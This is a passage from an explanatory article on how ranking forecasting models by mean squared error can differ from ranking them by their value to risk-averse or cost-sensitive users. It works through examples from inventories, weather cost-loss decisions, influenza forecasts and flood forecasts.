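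This happens because the utility function flattens out just below 1. With a large λ, 1,000 and 1,200 euros both lie on the flat part, so their utilities are almost equal. The formula converts that tiny difference into euros at a single rate, π*/U(π*), which is far too low for that part of the curve. The certainty equivalent avoids this because the logarithm in its formula undoes the flattening.

Fixed pay has a similar effect. If every payoff in the example rises by 1,000 euros, the model is still worth 200 euros more than the benchmark, but ΔV falls from 129 to 67 when λ is 0.001. This matters for the call centre, where most of the manager's income is fixed.

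If the benchmark's CE is negative, ΔV can grow with λ instead. In corn, the ΔV of 80% accuracy over 50% is about 26,200 dollars for the bold trader and 32,500 for the cautious one. At the highest λ in the corn and soybean simulations, 0.0001, the mean-variance formula implies a ΔV of roughly 70,000 dollars. That is nearly twice what perfect forecasts would earn, but the trader would still be willing to pay only about 26,000. So neither the size of ΔV nor its change with λ reliably shows what a user would pay.

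### The standard value of information

Decision analysts had a way of pricing information decades before V. The calculation compares the best the user can do without the information and the best they can do with it, choosing the action afresh for each thing they might learn. For a user who cares only about average money, the expected value of information (EVI) is

EVI = E[best average payoff given the signal] − best average payoff without the signal

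The value of information has two common definitions for users who dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* attributes the first, the increase in expected utility, to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), and the second, the most the user should pay for the information, to Howard (1967). It also credits LaValle (1968) with showing that the value of information is independent of wealth only under linear or exponential utility.

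ΔV is closer to Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure than to Howard's, since it equals the increase in expected utility multiplied by the constant π*/U(π*). However, Dorfman and McIntosh's trader must follow every forecast. In the standard calculation, free information cannot have negative value, because the user can ignore it. A user who knew that a forecast of price direction was right only 20% of the time would do the opposite, and would value it as highly as one that was right 80% of the time. Under Dorfman and McIntosh's trading rule, the same forecast would cause heavy losses. The fixed rule suits a user who follows forecasts mechanically, but it makes ΔV a measure of the forecast and the rule together.

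Bickel gives an example in which an oil company must decide whether to drill a well. The well's value is normally distributed with a mean of 10 million dollars and a standard deviation of 20 million, and not drilling earns nothing. Without more information, a company that cares only about its average payoff would drill and expect 10 million. With perfect information, it would drill only if the well was going to make money, and would expect 13.96 million. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.96 million dollars, much less than the expected payoff from using it. That payoff is also risky, since there is a 31% chance that the information will show the well would lose money, in which case the company will earn nothing. Neither of Dorfman and McIntosh's claims about perfect forecasts holds in this example.

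If the company is risk averse, with 1/λ equal to $100 million, perfect information is worth $4.90 million. Risk aversion lowers the CE of drilling without information by $2 million, to $8 million, but lowers the CE of deciding with perfect information by only about $1.1 million.

The opposite happens if the well's mean value is minus $10 million. Without information, the company would not drill and would earn zero for certain, an outcome whose value risk aversion cannot lower. Bickel's formula gives a value of information of $3.64 million for the risk-averse company, against $3.96 million for a risk-neutral one, which cares only about the average. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* proves that a risk-averse user never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one when a project does not make money on average. *Effects of Risk Aversion on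 the Value of Information* finds that the more risk-averse of two users values perfect information more highly when both would accept the investment without it. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, concludes that no characteristic of the decision maker consistently raises or consistently lowers the value of information.

If Dorfman and McIntosh's trader is free to stay out of the market, the trader is in the same position as the company that would not drill. Caution should then lower what the trader would pay for a forecast, as the CE columns indicate.

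Imperfect information can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Bickel's company could buy a seismic survey for 2 million dollars, with results that have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value. For the well with a mean of 10 million, Bickel's formulas give the survey a value of 0.83 million dollars for a risk-neutral company and 1.26 million for the risk-averse one. Both values are less than half the value of perfect information and below the survey's price, so neither company should buy it.

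## How unequal costs and thresholds change the order of models

The two rankings can differ even when the user is risk-neutral. Such a user would pay whatever a model adds to their average payoff, so ranking models by willingness to pay is the same as ranking them by the average cost of their errors. This ranking can differ from the ranking by MSE because errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, or because only some errors change what the user does.

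### Loss functions for unequal costs

Suppose a shop loses 4 euros on every unit it runs short and 1 euro on every unit left over. If it orders exactly what a model forecasts, a forecast 3 units too low costs 12 euros and a forecast 3 units too high costs 3 euros. Economists call this lin-lin loss, because the cost is linear on both sides of zero error but can have a different slope on each. Quad-quad loss uses the square of the error instead of its size, again with a separate weight for each direction.

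Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann combined the two in *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (2005). Bastianin and colleagues use the same function for their call centres:

L(e) = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^k

The term 1(e < 0) equals 1 for an over-forecast and 0 otherwise, so under-forecasts get weight α and over-forecasts get weight 1 − α. The formula gives lin-lin loss when k = 1 and quad-quad loss when k = 2. The shop's costs correspond to k = 1 and α = 0.8, apart from a factor of 5 that doesn't affect rankings. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, the loss is half the squared error, so the ranking is the same as by MSE.

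The best forecast depends on the loss function. Under lin-lin loss, raising the forecast by one unit saves the shop 4 euros if demand is higher than the forecast and costs it 1 euro if not. Raising it therefore pays until the probability that demand is at or below the forecast reaches 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. This level is called the 80% quantile of demand, and it is the amount the shop should order. Under quad-quad loss, the best forecast is an expectile. Gneiting sets out both results. At the expectile, the average shortfall multiplied by α equals the average surplus multiplied by 1 − α, where days without a shortfall or surplus count as zero. With α = 0.5, the expectile is the mean.

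In the earlier example, where 900, 1,000 and 1,400 calls were equally likely, the mean was 1,100. With α = 0.8, the expectile is 1,250 and the quantile is 1,400. At 4 euros per missing unit and 1 euro per surplus unit, forecasting the mean costs 500 euros on average, while forecasting the quantile costs 300.

Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concludes that forecasts of the mean are best only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters should generally supply the whole predicted distribution. One reason is that the right margin above the mean may change from day to day. If demand is normally distributed, a shop that stocks to the 80% quantile needs a margin of 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. That is 84 units on ordinary days, if the standard deviation is 100, and 252 units before holidays, if it is 300. *Optimal Prediction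 Under Asymmetric Loss* derives the more general result that the best forecast is biased and that the best amount of bias usually varies over time. Two models can therefore have the same point forecasts and the same MSE, while only one predicts the volatility that the shop needs to set its margin.

Bias in a published forecast may be deliberate for the same reason. Surveys have often found bias in economic forecasts, and many researchers concluded that the forecasters were irrational. But Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the usual tests are poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from one with unequal costs, even when the costs are only slightly unequal. With their flexible loss function, a researcher can infer from the forecasts the α that would make them rational. Under lin-lin loss, for example, a forecaster who under-forecasts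 20% of the time behaves as if α were 0.8. A user who adds a margin to such a forecast without checking its record may duplicate one the forecaster has already included.

### Can the user add a margin?

Suppose the shop can choose between two models, again with invented figures. Model A forecasts 3 units too few or 3 too many with equal chance, so its MSE is 9. Model B is exactly right half the time and forecasts 7 units too many the other half, so its MSE is 24.5. On average, model A costs the shop (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 euros a day and model B costs 7/2 = 3.5 euros. A risk-neutral shop would pay up to 4 euros a day to use B instead of A, although B's MSE is nearly three times as large.

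The shop could use A better by adding 3 units to each of its forecasts. The errors would then be 0 or −6, and the cost would fall to 3 euros. No such adjustment improves B, because adding a unit raises its cost by 1 euro a day and subtracting one raises it by 1.5. So A ranks first again, as it did by MSE. B's only advantage was an upward bias that happened to suit the shop, and anyone can add a bias to a forecast for free.

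This objection is strong, and it applies to many published claims that accuracy and value conflict, but it does not always restore the order by MSE. For example, two more models, C and D, are both exactly right nine days in ten. On the tenth day, model C forecasts 12 units too many and model D forecasts 12 too few.

| Model | Errors | MSE | Cost as forecast (euros) | Best margin | Cost with best margin |
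|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −3, equal chance | 9 | 7.5 | +3 | 3 |
| B | 0 or −7, equal chance | 24.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 (90%) or −12 (10%) | 14.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 (90%) or +12 (10%) | 14.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

C and D have the same MSE and the same error variance, but D costs the shop four times as much. A margin large enough to prevent D's rare shortages would leave the shop with surplus stock on all the other days. C is also cheaper than A after A's correction, despite its higher MSE, because MSE squares errors. A rare error of 12 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 3 but costs the shop only four times as much. A shop for which shortages and surpluses were equally costly would also prefer C to A.

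A margin works best when the models' error distributions have the same shape and differ only in their average and spread. The shop also has to know its own costs and have a long enough record of past errors from a period when the model behaved as it does now. The more unequal the costs, the longer the record it needs. If a unit short costs 19 times as much as a unit left over, the right margin is the 95% quantile of past errors, and 20 past days provide only about one error beyond it. Some users cannot adjust the forecast, because software passes it straight to an ordering system or because they receive only a warning with no number. For them, the relevant cost is that of the uncorrected forecast.

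### Evidence from inventories

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare the root mean squared error and the cost of seven models for one food department of Walmart's Californian stores. Their simulated shop orders exactly the forecast, with no margin. A surplus unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 2, 5 or 10. The figures for the best two models, both neural networks, and for two older statistical methods are:

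| Model | RMSE | Cost at shortage cost 2 | At 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 |
| Holt-Winters | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |

The costs imply that the LSTM leaves the shop 0.615 units short on an average day and the temporal CNN 0.595, while their average surpluses are 0.627 and 0.697 units. The temporal CNN becomes cheaper once a missing unit costs more than 3.5 times as much as a surplus one. But the reversals are small. The other three models keep their places, and even at a shortage cost of 10 the temporal CNN is only 2% cheaper than the LSTM. The test period was also just 28 days. And a shop with a shortage cost of 10 should order the 91% quantile of demand, so it has little reason to order the point forecast.

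In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulate a shop that uses each model to predict the full distribution of demand for 28,903 Walmart product series. The shop stocks up to the 80%, 90% or 95% quantile, depending on whether a missing unit costs 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a surplus one. They measure accuracy with a score similar to the MSE but for whole distributions, which sums the squared differences between the predicted cumulative probabilities and what happened. Among the four individual models, a Poisson model was the most accurate and gave the shop the lowest costs at all three cost ratios. The least accurate model always gave the highest costs, and only the two in the middle changed places.

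The agreement between cost and accuracy weakened when Wang and colleagues averaged the four models' distributions. At a shortage cost of 9, averaging with weights chosen to minimise past cost gave the lowest cost of any method, 92.3, with an accuracy score of 1.67 (lower is better). The Poisson model had a better score, 1.13, but cost 93.9, so a user who chose it for its accuracy would have paid about 2% more.

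Spare parts are harder to forecast than groceries, since months can pass without any demand. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios and passed seven models' forecasts to a stock system that adds its own safety stock. Random Forest had the lowest RMSE, 0.59. Croston's method, which forecasts the size of orders and the gaps between them separately, had the lowest total cost despite an RMSE of 0.67, though Random Forest cost only about 1% more. XGBoost's RMSE of 0.60 was almost as good as Random Forest's, but its forecasts cost 9% more to act on.

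*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) provides the most direct test of the margin objection, using data from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. It ranked 38 forecasting methods by accuracy and by the share of 20,330 real orders that the company could have filled with no parts missing. When every method used the same rule for safety stock, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.555, so more accurate methods tended to give worse service. The company could have filled 54% of orders using TimesFM, a general-purpose model trained in advance on many other time series, and 86% using Croston's method. Croston's method tends to forecast too much in months without demand, so the company would have held 3.8 times as much stock with it.

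Chin and colleagues then chose a separate safety factor for each method to minimise its cost. The correlation shrank to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). When they chose factors to maximise each method's service instead, the correlation was −0.384 and still significant. Even at the largest safety factor they tried, stock based on TimesFM's forecasts filled no more than 63% of orders, while the methods that over-forecast reached 97 or 98%. One likely reason is that the safety stock is a multiple of each method's own estimate of how much demand varies, so a larger multiple may not add enough stock if the method underestimates both demand and its variability.

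These results probably overstate the conflict between MSE and value. Chin and colleagues measured accuracy by scaled absolute error, which favours forecasts of the median, and 70% of the monthly demands in their data were zero. Squared error favours forecasts of the mean and would penalise persistent under-forecasting more heavily. The ranking by service also leaves out the cost of stock. The six methods that met the company's service target needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as much stock as a simple forecast that repeats the last month's demand. On Walmart data, where zero months were rare, accuracy and service were positively correlated (0.359).

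They also corrected the bias inside Chronos-2, another general-purpose model, which rescales each series around its average before forecasting. When they used the average of only the months with demand, the model's scaled error rose from 0.831 to 0.948, but the share of orders filled rose from 54% to 63%. This required no retraining, only access to the model's internals, which a customer buying finished forecasts would not have.

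### Thresholds

Ranking models by MSE can reverse their order of value to a decision maker even when all wrong decisions cost the same. Suppose a manager opens a second production line whenever the forecast is above 100 units, and a wrong decision costs the same in either direction. Actual demand alternates between 101 and 99. One model forecasts 98 when demand will be 101 and 102 when it will be 99. Its MSE is 9, but the manager who uses it makes the wrong decision every time. Another model forecasts 121 when demand will be 101 and 79 when it will be 99. It leads the manager to the right decision every time, although its MSE is 400.

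No margin can fix the more accurate model, since adding 3 to each forecast would only make the manager open the line every day. A manager with a long record might notice that the forecasts point the wrong way and do the opposite, but a real case would be harder to spot than this extreme one. An error generally matters when it moves the forecast across the threshold. For example, a forecast of 150 when demand is 300 is off by 150 units but costs this manager nothing.

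Squared error can be interpreted as a sum of losses over thresholds. If there is one user for every possible threshold, and each acts when the forecast is above their threshold, an error misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the outcome. If each misled user loses an amount equal to the distance between the outcome and their threshold, the total loss is half the squared error. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proves a general version of this, in which every scoring rule suited to the mean is a weighted mixture of these single-threshold losses. The MSE is therefore a reasonable summary for a forecaster whose users have thresholds spread evenly over the range of outcomes. For a user with a single threshold, most of the errors it counts may be irrelevant.

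Large forecast errors can also be harmless for batteries connected to an electricity grid, which earn money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) points out that two price forecasts leading to the same charging schedule have exactly the same value, whatever their errors. If the prices over four hours will be 48, 50, 58 and 60 euros, a battery should charge in the first hour and discharge in the last, earning 12 euros per unit. A forecast that is 20 euros too high in every hour leads to this schedule, despite an MSE of 400. A forecast of 50, 49, 60 and 59 has an MSE of only 2.5, but it leads the battery to charge in the second hour and discharge in the third, earning 8 euros. The price level can still matter, because real batteries lose some energy, so a small price gap may not justify a cycle when prices are high.

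### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have studied threshold decisions since at least the 1960s, using a model with two actions and two outcomes. A user can either pay a cost, C, to protect against bad weather or do nothing. If they do nothing and bad weather comes, they suffer a larger loss, L.

| | Bad weather | No bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If bad weather has probability p and would cause a loss L, doing nothing costs pL on average. A risk-neutral user should therefore pay the cost C of protection when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If protecting a 100-euro crop from frost costs 8 euros, the user should protect it when the forecast probability of frost is above 8%. If protection costs 45 euros, the threshold rises to 45%.

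Granger and Hashem Pesaran brought this kind of problem to economists in *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (2000), noting that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. In a general problem with two states and two actions, the user gains g by acting if the event happens and loses h by acting if it does not. If the event has probability p, acting is worthwhile on average when pg is greater than (1 − p)h, so the threshold is h/(g + h). In the weather example, g is L − C and h is C, so the threshold is again C/L. The same reasoning gave the shop its 80% quantile.

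To measure a forecast's value in this model, one compares the user's average expense with the forecast, E_f, with their expense when they know only how often the event has happened in the past, E_b. A user who knows only this frequency either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. The saving is then divided by what a perfect forecast would save, with E_p as the expense under perfect forecasts:

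Value score = (E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p)

The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that saves nothing and negative for one that costs the user money. *Predictability and economic value* expresses it in terms of the hit rate H, which is the share of events with a warning, and the false alarm rate F, the share of non-events with a warning. If the event happens with frequency s, the expense with the forecast is

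E_f = s × H × C + s × (1 − H) × L + (1 − s) × F × C

A hypothetical warning service has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% for an event that happens 30% of the time and causes a loss of 100 euros. If protection costs 30 euros, the average expense is 17.4 euros with the warnings, 30 without them and 9 with perfect forecasts, so the value score is 0.6. With the same accuracy, the score falls to 0.03 if protection costs 10 euros, because always protecting costs only slightly more than following the warnings. At 70 euros it is −0.29, because protecting after false alarms costs more than the correct warnings save.

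The score peaks for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, where it equals H − F. Meteorologists already used this difference, called the Kuipers score, to measure accuracy. It matches the forecast's value score exactly for that user but can mislead users with other cost-loss ratios. Granger and Pesaran link it to the tests that finance researchers use to judge whether an investor can time the market.

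Probability forecasts suit more users than yes-or-no warnings because each user can apply their own threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, following them never costs a user more on average than relying on the historical frequency. This is because the user takes the action that is cheaper on average for each forecast probability, whereas a user relying on the historical frequency takes the same action every day.

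Even when two forecasts are both calibrated, the more accurate one can be less valuable. Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that in the cost-loss model, a forecast's accuracy can rise while its value to a user falls. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the MSE of probability forecasts when an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. An example with frost on 30% of days shows how this can happen. Service X forecasts a 10% chance of frost on half of the days and 50% on the other half. Service Y forecasts 0% on a quarter of the days and 40% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but X is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.18 for Y.

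Without a forecast, a grower who can protect a 100-euro crop for 8 euros would always protect it. X's forecasts are never below 8%, so the grower still protects every day and X is worth nothing. Y identifies days when protection is unnecessary, which saves the grower an average of 2 euros a day. If protection costs 45 euros instead, Y is worth nothing because its highest forecast, 40%, is too low to justify protection, while X saves 2.50 euros a day. Neither grower could do better by adjusting the forecasts, since each already responds to them in the cheapest way. The objection that removed model B's advantage therefore doesn't apply to this reversal.

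NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* suggests plotting the value of each forecasting system against the cost-loss ratio, so that each user can find their own ratio on the chart. The basic model treats each day separately, which may be wrong for a city hit by several storms in a row. *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) extends it to AI weather models, letting losses compound after repeated misses and trust fall after repeated false alarms. In the paper's case studies of cities exposed to natural hazards, forecast value depended on these additions as well as on the costs.

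### Influenza forecasts ranked by value

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to a health authority that must decide at the start of each influenza season whether to prepare for a severe one, for example with a vaccination campaign or extra vaccine doses. The forecasts come from the FluSight Challenge, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which research groups submit probability distributions for the course of the season.

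A season counted as severe if visits for influenza-like illness peaked at more than 6.6% of all outpatient visits. Gerlee and colleagues took the probability of a severe season from each model's forecast in the first week when such visits exceeded the CDC's seasonal baseline. The authority prepares if this probability is higher than its cost-loss ratio. They compared this authority with one that always uses the historical frequency of severe seasons, 32%, as its forecast.

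The true cost-loss ratio is unknown, so each model's value score was averaged over all ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The FluSight organisers had earlier ranked the models by a log score, which rewards a model for assigning a high probability to what happened.

| Model | Average value score | Position by log score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-BMA | 0.47 | second to last |
| ReichLab-KDE | 0.06 | last |
| Delphi-Density1 | −0.10 | close to the top |
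| Delphi-Density2 | −0.10 | top |
| LANL-DBM | −0.18 | close to the top |
| ReichLab-KCDE | −0.24 | close to the top |
| CU-EAKFC-SIRS | −2.60 | in between |

The two models with positive averages had the worst log scores. ReichLab-KDE does not use data from the current season. A weighted combination of the models also had a negative average. Value varied a good deal with the cost-loss ratio, and most of the models had positive value at some ratios. LANL-DBM, ReichLab-KCDE and the two Delphi models did badly when preparation cost very little compared with the loss, and better at higher ratios.

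CU-BMA gave 2017, the only severe season, a 54.5% probability of being severe. It gave the other seasons probabilities of 38.5%, 9.3% and four values below 3%. An authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only in 2017, as it would have with a perfect forecast, so the value score at that ratio is 1. At ratios above 0.545, the authority would never have prepared, whether it used CU-BMA or the historical frequency, so the score is 0.

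Gerlee and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the direction of the errors. They compare two models that predict normal distributions with the same variance, one centred a fixed amount above the true mean and the other the same amount below it. The two have the same expected log score. They also have the same expected score on another common measure, the weighted interval score, and the same MSE. If both lead to the same action, their expenses are equal. If they lead to different actions, the authority prepares under the model that over-forecasts and pays C, while under the other it does nothing and expects to lose pL, where p is the true probability of a severe season. The difference in expected expense is

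ΔE = C − pL = L × (C/L − p)

With a loss of 10 million dollars and a preparation cost of 2 million, over-forecasting saves 1.2 million on average if the true probability is 32%, and costs an extra 1 million on average if it is 10%. Whether over-forecasting or under-forecasting is worse depends on the authority's costs and on how common severe seasons are, so no fixed penalty for over-forecasting would suit every authority.

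The formula is sound, but the ranking in the table is weak evidence because it rests on seven seasons, only one of them severe. An eighth season was excluded because illness never crossed the baseline. If CU-BMA had given the 2017 season a probability of 45% instead of 54.5%, its value score at a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would have fallen from 1 to 0. The historical frequency of 32% was also far above the one in seven observed in these seasons, so it was easy to beat at some ratios. A forecaster who gave a severe season zero probability every year would have had an average value score of about zero, higher than five of the seven models in the table.

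The log scores also cover the challenge's seasonal forecasts, while the value score covers one yes-or-no event forecast per season. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings may come from this difference and not from the costs. Because the log score is not the MSE, the study does not directly show how a ranking by squared error would have compared.

Gerlee and colleagues also repeated the calculation with forecasts made one to five weeks later. CU-EAKFC-SIRS became more valuable as the season went on. LANL-DBM became less valuable, although its accuracy score in the original evaluation had improved slightly as the peak approached. Murphy and Ehrendorfer described this pattern, but with one severe season it could easily be chance. Gerlee and colleagues suggest using weekly events instead, such as whether illness will rise by half within four weeks, which would provide many more decisions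 to score.

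## What risk aversion adds to the ranking

The users in the previous section were risk-neutral, so the reversals there came from costs and thresholds. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, suppose a user's payoff is minus the squared error, −e². Over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size then reduce the payoff equally, and there is no threshold. The average payoff is minus the MSE, so a risk-neutral user would always rank models by MSE, but a risk-averse user might not.

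### A reversal with symmetric payoffs

Suppose a steady model misses by 2 every time, too high or too low with equal chance, so its MSE is 4. An erratic model is exactly right 97% of the time and misses by 10 the other 3%, again in either direction, so its MSE is 3. For a user with λ = 0.05, the certainty equivalents are

steady: CE = −4

erratic: CE = −(1/0.05) × log(0.97 + 0.03 × e^5) = −33.8

The user would pay 29.8 to switch from the erratic model to the steady one, although the erratic model has the lower MSE. Adding a margin to either model's forecasts would make them worse, because the errors are symmetric around zero. The erratic model ranks first only for users with λ below about 0.0057.

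With this payoff, ranking by CE is the same as ranking by the average of exp(λe²), where e is the forecast error. This is a symmetric loss function, but it is much steeper than squared error. Under squared error, an error of 10 counts 25 times as much as an error of 2. Under the steeper function with λ = 0.05, it counts about 670 times as much, measured from the function's value at zero error. In a single decision, a risk-averse user therefore ranks models exactly as a risk-neutral user with this steeper loss function would.

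The order by MSE survives if every model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the variance is σ², which is then also the MSE, the average of e^(λe²) is 1/√(1 − 2λσ²), so

CE = (1/(2λ)) × log(1 − 2λσ²)

The CE falls as σ² rises. At λ = 0.05, it is −3.57 for an MSE of 3 and −5.11 for an MSE of 4. But the formula holds only when 2λσ² is below 1, which here means an MSE below 10. Above that, e^(λe²) grows faster than the probability of large errors shrinks, so its average is infinite and the CE cannot rank two such models. Real users can usually lose only a limited amount, which would keep the average finite.

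The condition that the errors average zero is also necessary. A model that is always exactly 2 too low has an MSE of 4 and a CE of −4, while an unbiased normal model with an MSE of 3.5 has a lower CE of −4.31. A user who noticed the constant error could correct it by adding 2 to each forecast.

### How large the stakes must be

The risk premium is the average payoff minus the CE. The table gives the premium for a user with 1/λ = 100 euros who wins or loses the same sum on a coin flip.

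| Stake (euros) | Risk premium (euros) | Premium as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 100 | 43.4 | 43% |
| 500 | 430.7 | 86% |

Risk aversion hardly matters when the stakes are small compared with 1/λ, and dominates when they are comparable or larger. Bickel measures risk by a similar ratio, the standard deviation of the payoff divided by 1/λ. For the oil well this ratio is 0.2, so the risk premium is a tenth of the standard deviation.

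A user who makes many decisions should compare 1/λ with the stake in each independent decision. If two payoffs are independent, then

E[e^(−λ(π₁ + π₂))] = E[e^(−λπ₁)] × E[e^(−λπ₂)]

Taking logs and dividing by −λ shows that the CE of the two together is the sum of their separate CEs, and the risk premiums add up too. A hundred independent flips for 1 euro each have a total premium of 0.50 euros, while a single flip for 100 euros has a premium of 43.4 euros.

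In Dorfman and McIntosh's corn example, the cautious and bold traders' certainty equivalents differ only slightly at 80% accuracy. By the mean-variance shortcut, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 3,200 dollars for the year, or roughly 205 dollars a day if the days are independent. Both figures are small compared with 1/λ, which is 50,000 dollars even for the cautious trader.

Independence is a strong assumption for forecast errors. If a model fails throughout a recession, a hundred small losses may occur together, and the relevant stake is then closer to their sum than to any one of them.

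### The value of a variance forecast

Some forecasts tell the user how uncertain an outcome is without changing its predicted average. Suppose an investor can hold any amount of an asset that earns 2 euros per unit on average each day, with normally distributed returns. The standard deviation is 10 euros on calm days and 30 euros on turbulent days, which are equally common. If the investor holds a units and the variance per unit is v, the CE is

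CE = 2a − (λ/2) × a² × v

The best holding is 2/(λv), which gives a CE of 2/(λv).

With λ = 0.01, an investor who knows what kind of day is coming holds 2 units on calm days and 0.22 on turbulent ones, for an average CE of about 1.11 euros a day. An investor who doesn't know uses the average variance of 500 and holds 0.4 units every day, for a CE of about 0.40 euros. The variance forecast is therefore worth about 0.71 euros a day. Both investors forecast an average return of 2 euros every day, so their return forecasts have the same MSE.

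A risk-neutral investor would buy as much of the asset as possible every day and pay nothing for the variance forecast, so all of the forecast's value in this example comes from risk aversion. The shop in the previous section is also risk-neutral, but it would pay for a variance forecast to set its margin.

### Do risk-averse users pay more for forecasts?

The investor is another counterexample to Dorfman and McIntosh's conclusion that more risk-averse people value accurate forecasts more. Doubling λ from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the value of the variance forecast, because a more cautious investor holds less of the asset. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors* (Kihlstrom, 2022) surveys several papers that also find that more risk-averse investors value information less.

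For other decisions, the value can rise and then fall. Consider again the grower who can protect a 100-euro crop from frost, which comes on 30% of days, for 45 euros. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, derive the probability above which a user with exponential utility should protect:

p = (e^(λC) − 1) / (e^(λL) − 1)

This approaches the usual C/L as λ approaches zero, and falls as λ rises. The grower can again choose between service X, which forecasts a 10% or 50% chance of frost, and service Y, which forecasts 0% or 40% and has the worse Brier score. The last three columns show the most the grower would pay, in euros a day, for a forecast instead of knowing only the historical frequency.

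| Grower | Protects above | Service X | Service Y | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 45% | 2.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| λ = 0.01 | 33% | 10.1 | 6.1 | 25.8 |
| λ = 0.05 | 5.8% | 0 | 5.1 | 19.7 |

At λ = 0.05, Y is worth more than X. This grower protects the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 5.8%, and X never forecasts less than 10%, so a grower using X always protects. Risk aversion has reversed the order by lowering the grower's threshold, with the forecasts, costs and weather unchanged.

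The values rise and then fall because the grower's default action changes. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, explain this for patients deciding whether to have a treatment that helps the sick but harms the healthy. If the disease is rare, patients would go untreated without a test, so a perfect test helps those who turn out to be sick. This improves the worse outcome and narrows the spread, so risk aversion raises the test's value. If the disease is common, everyone would take the treatment without a test, so the test spares healthy people the treatment's side effects. This improves the better outcome and widens the spread, so risk aversion lowers the test's value.

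Similarly, the growers in the first two rows would leave the crop unprotected without a forecast, so a forecast lets them avoid the worst outcome. The grower at λ = 0.05 would protect it every day, so a forecast only saves the cost of protection on some days. Without a forecast, growers switch from never protecting the crop to always protecting it at a λ of about 0.013.

*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* proves that if two users would both reject an investment without information, the more risk-averse one values both perfect and partial information less. It also proves that if both would accept the investment, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, but this need not hold for partial information.

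Economists have known for decades that risk aversion has no consistent effect on the value of information. Bleichrodt and colleagues trace the finding to J. P. Gould's *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information* (1974), published seven years before Hilton's paper. Eeckhoudt and Godfroid's *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information* (2000) covered the subject in a journal for economics teachers. A riskier environment has no consistent effect either. According to Chalfant and colleagues, Gould showed that greater risk makes information more valuable when the payoff is linear in the uncertain quantity. Laffont later found that greater risk, defined differently, generally makes information less valuable.

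Two studies find that the value always rises with risk aversion, but neither measures it as a flat price, which is what a grower needs when deciding whether to subscribe at a fixed fee. Chalfant and colleagues obtain this result for their contract in which the payment depends on the outcome and the seller bears the risk. Under such a contract, a perfect frost forecast would be worth 16.5, 28.1 and 31.5 euros to the three growers. Bleichrodt and colleagues obtain the same result by also counting the benefit of no longer being at risk once the test result is known.

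### Flood forecasts for a risk-averse city

Matte and colleagues used real forecasts for the Montmorency River in Quebec, which floods often, to test the effect of risk aversion. They compared three ensembles, which are sets of possible river flows representing a forecast's uncertainty. The first, called "dressed" forecasts, put a spread based on past errors around a single forecast, and was similar to what the province already issued. The second ran 20 weather forecasts through a model of the river. The third did the same but added uncertainty about the river basin's initial state.

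They measured accuracy with a continuous version of the whole-distribution score that Wang and colleagues used for inventories. Over 2011–2014, the dressed forecasts were more accurate up to 18 hours ahead. Beyond that, the weather ensembles were more accurate, and their advantage grew up to the five-day limit.

Matte and colleagues valued the forecasts by simulating a city that chooses how much to spend on emergency measures. Each dollar spent prevents a fixed amount of damage until none is left. Physical damage reaches at most 375,000 dollars, but the city had spent more than the predicted damage during a flood in 2014. The researchers therefore multiplied damage by a factor between 1.5 and 10 to account for concerns such as safety and stress. The risk aversion coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.01.

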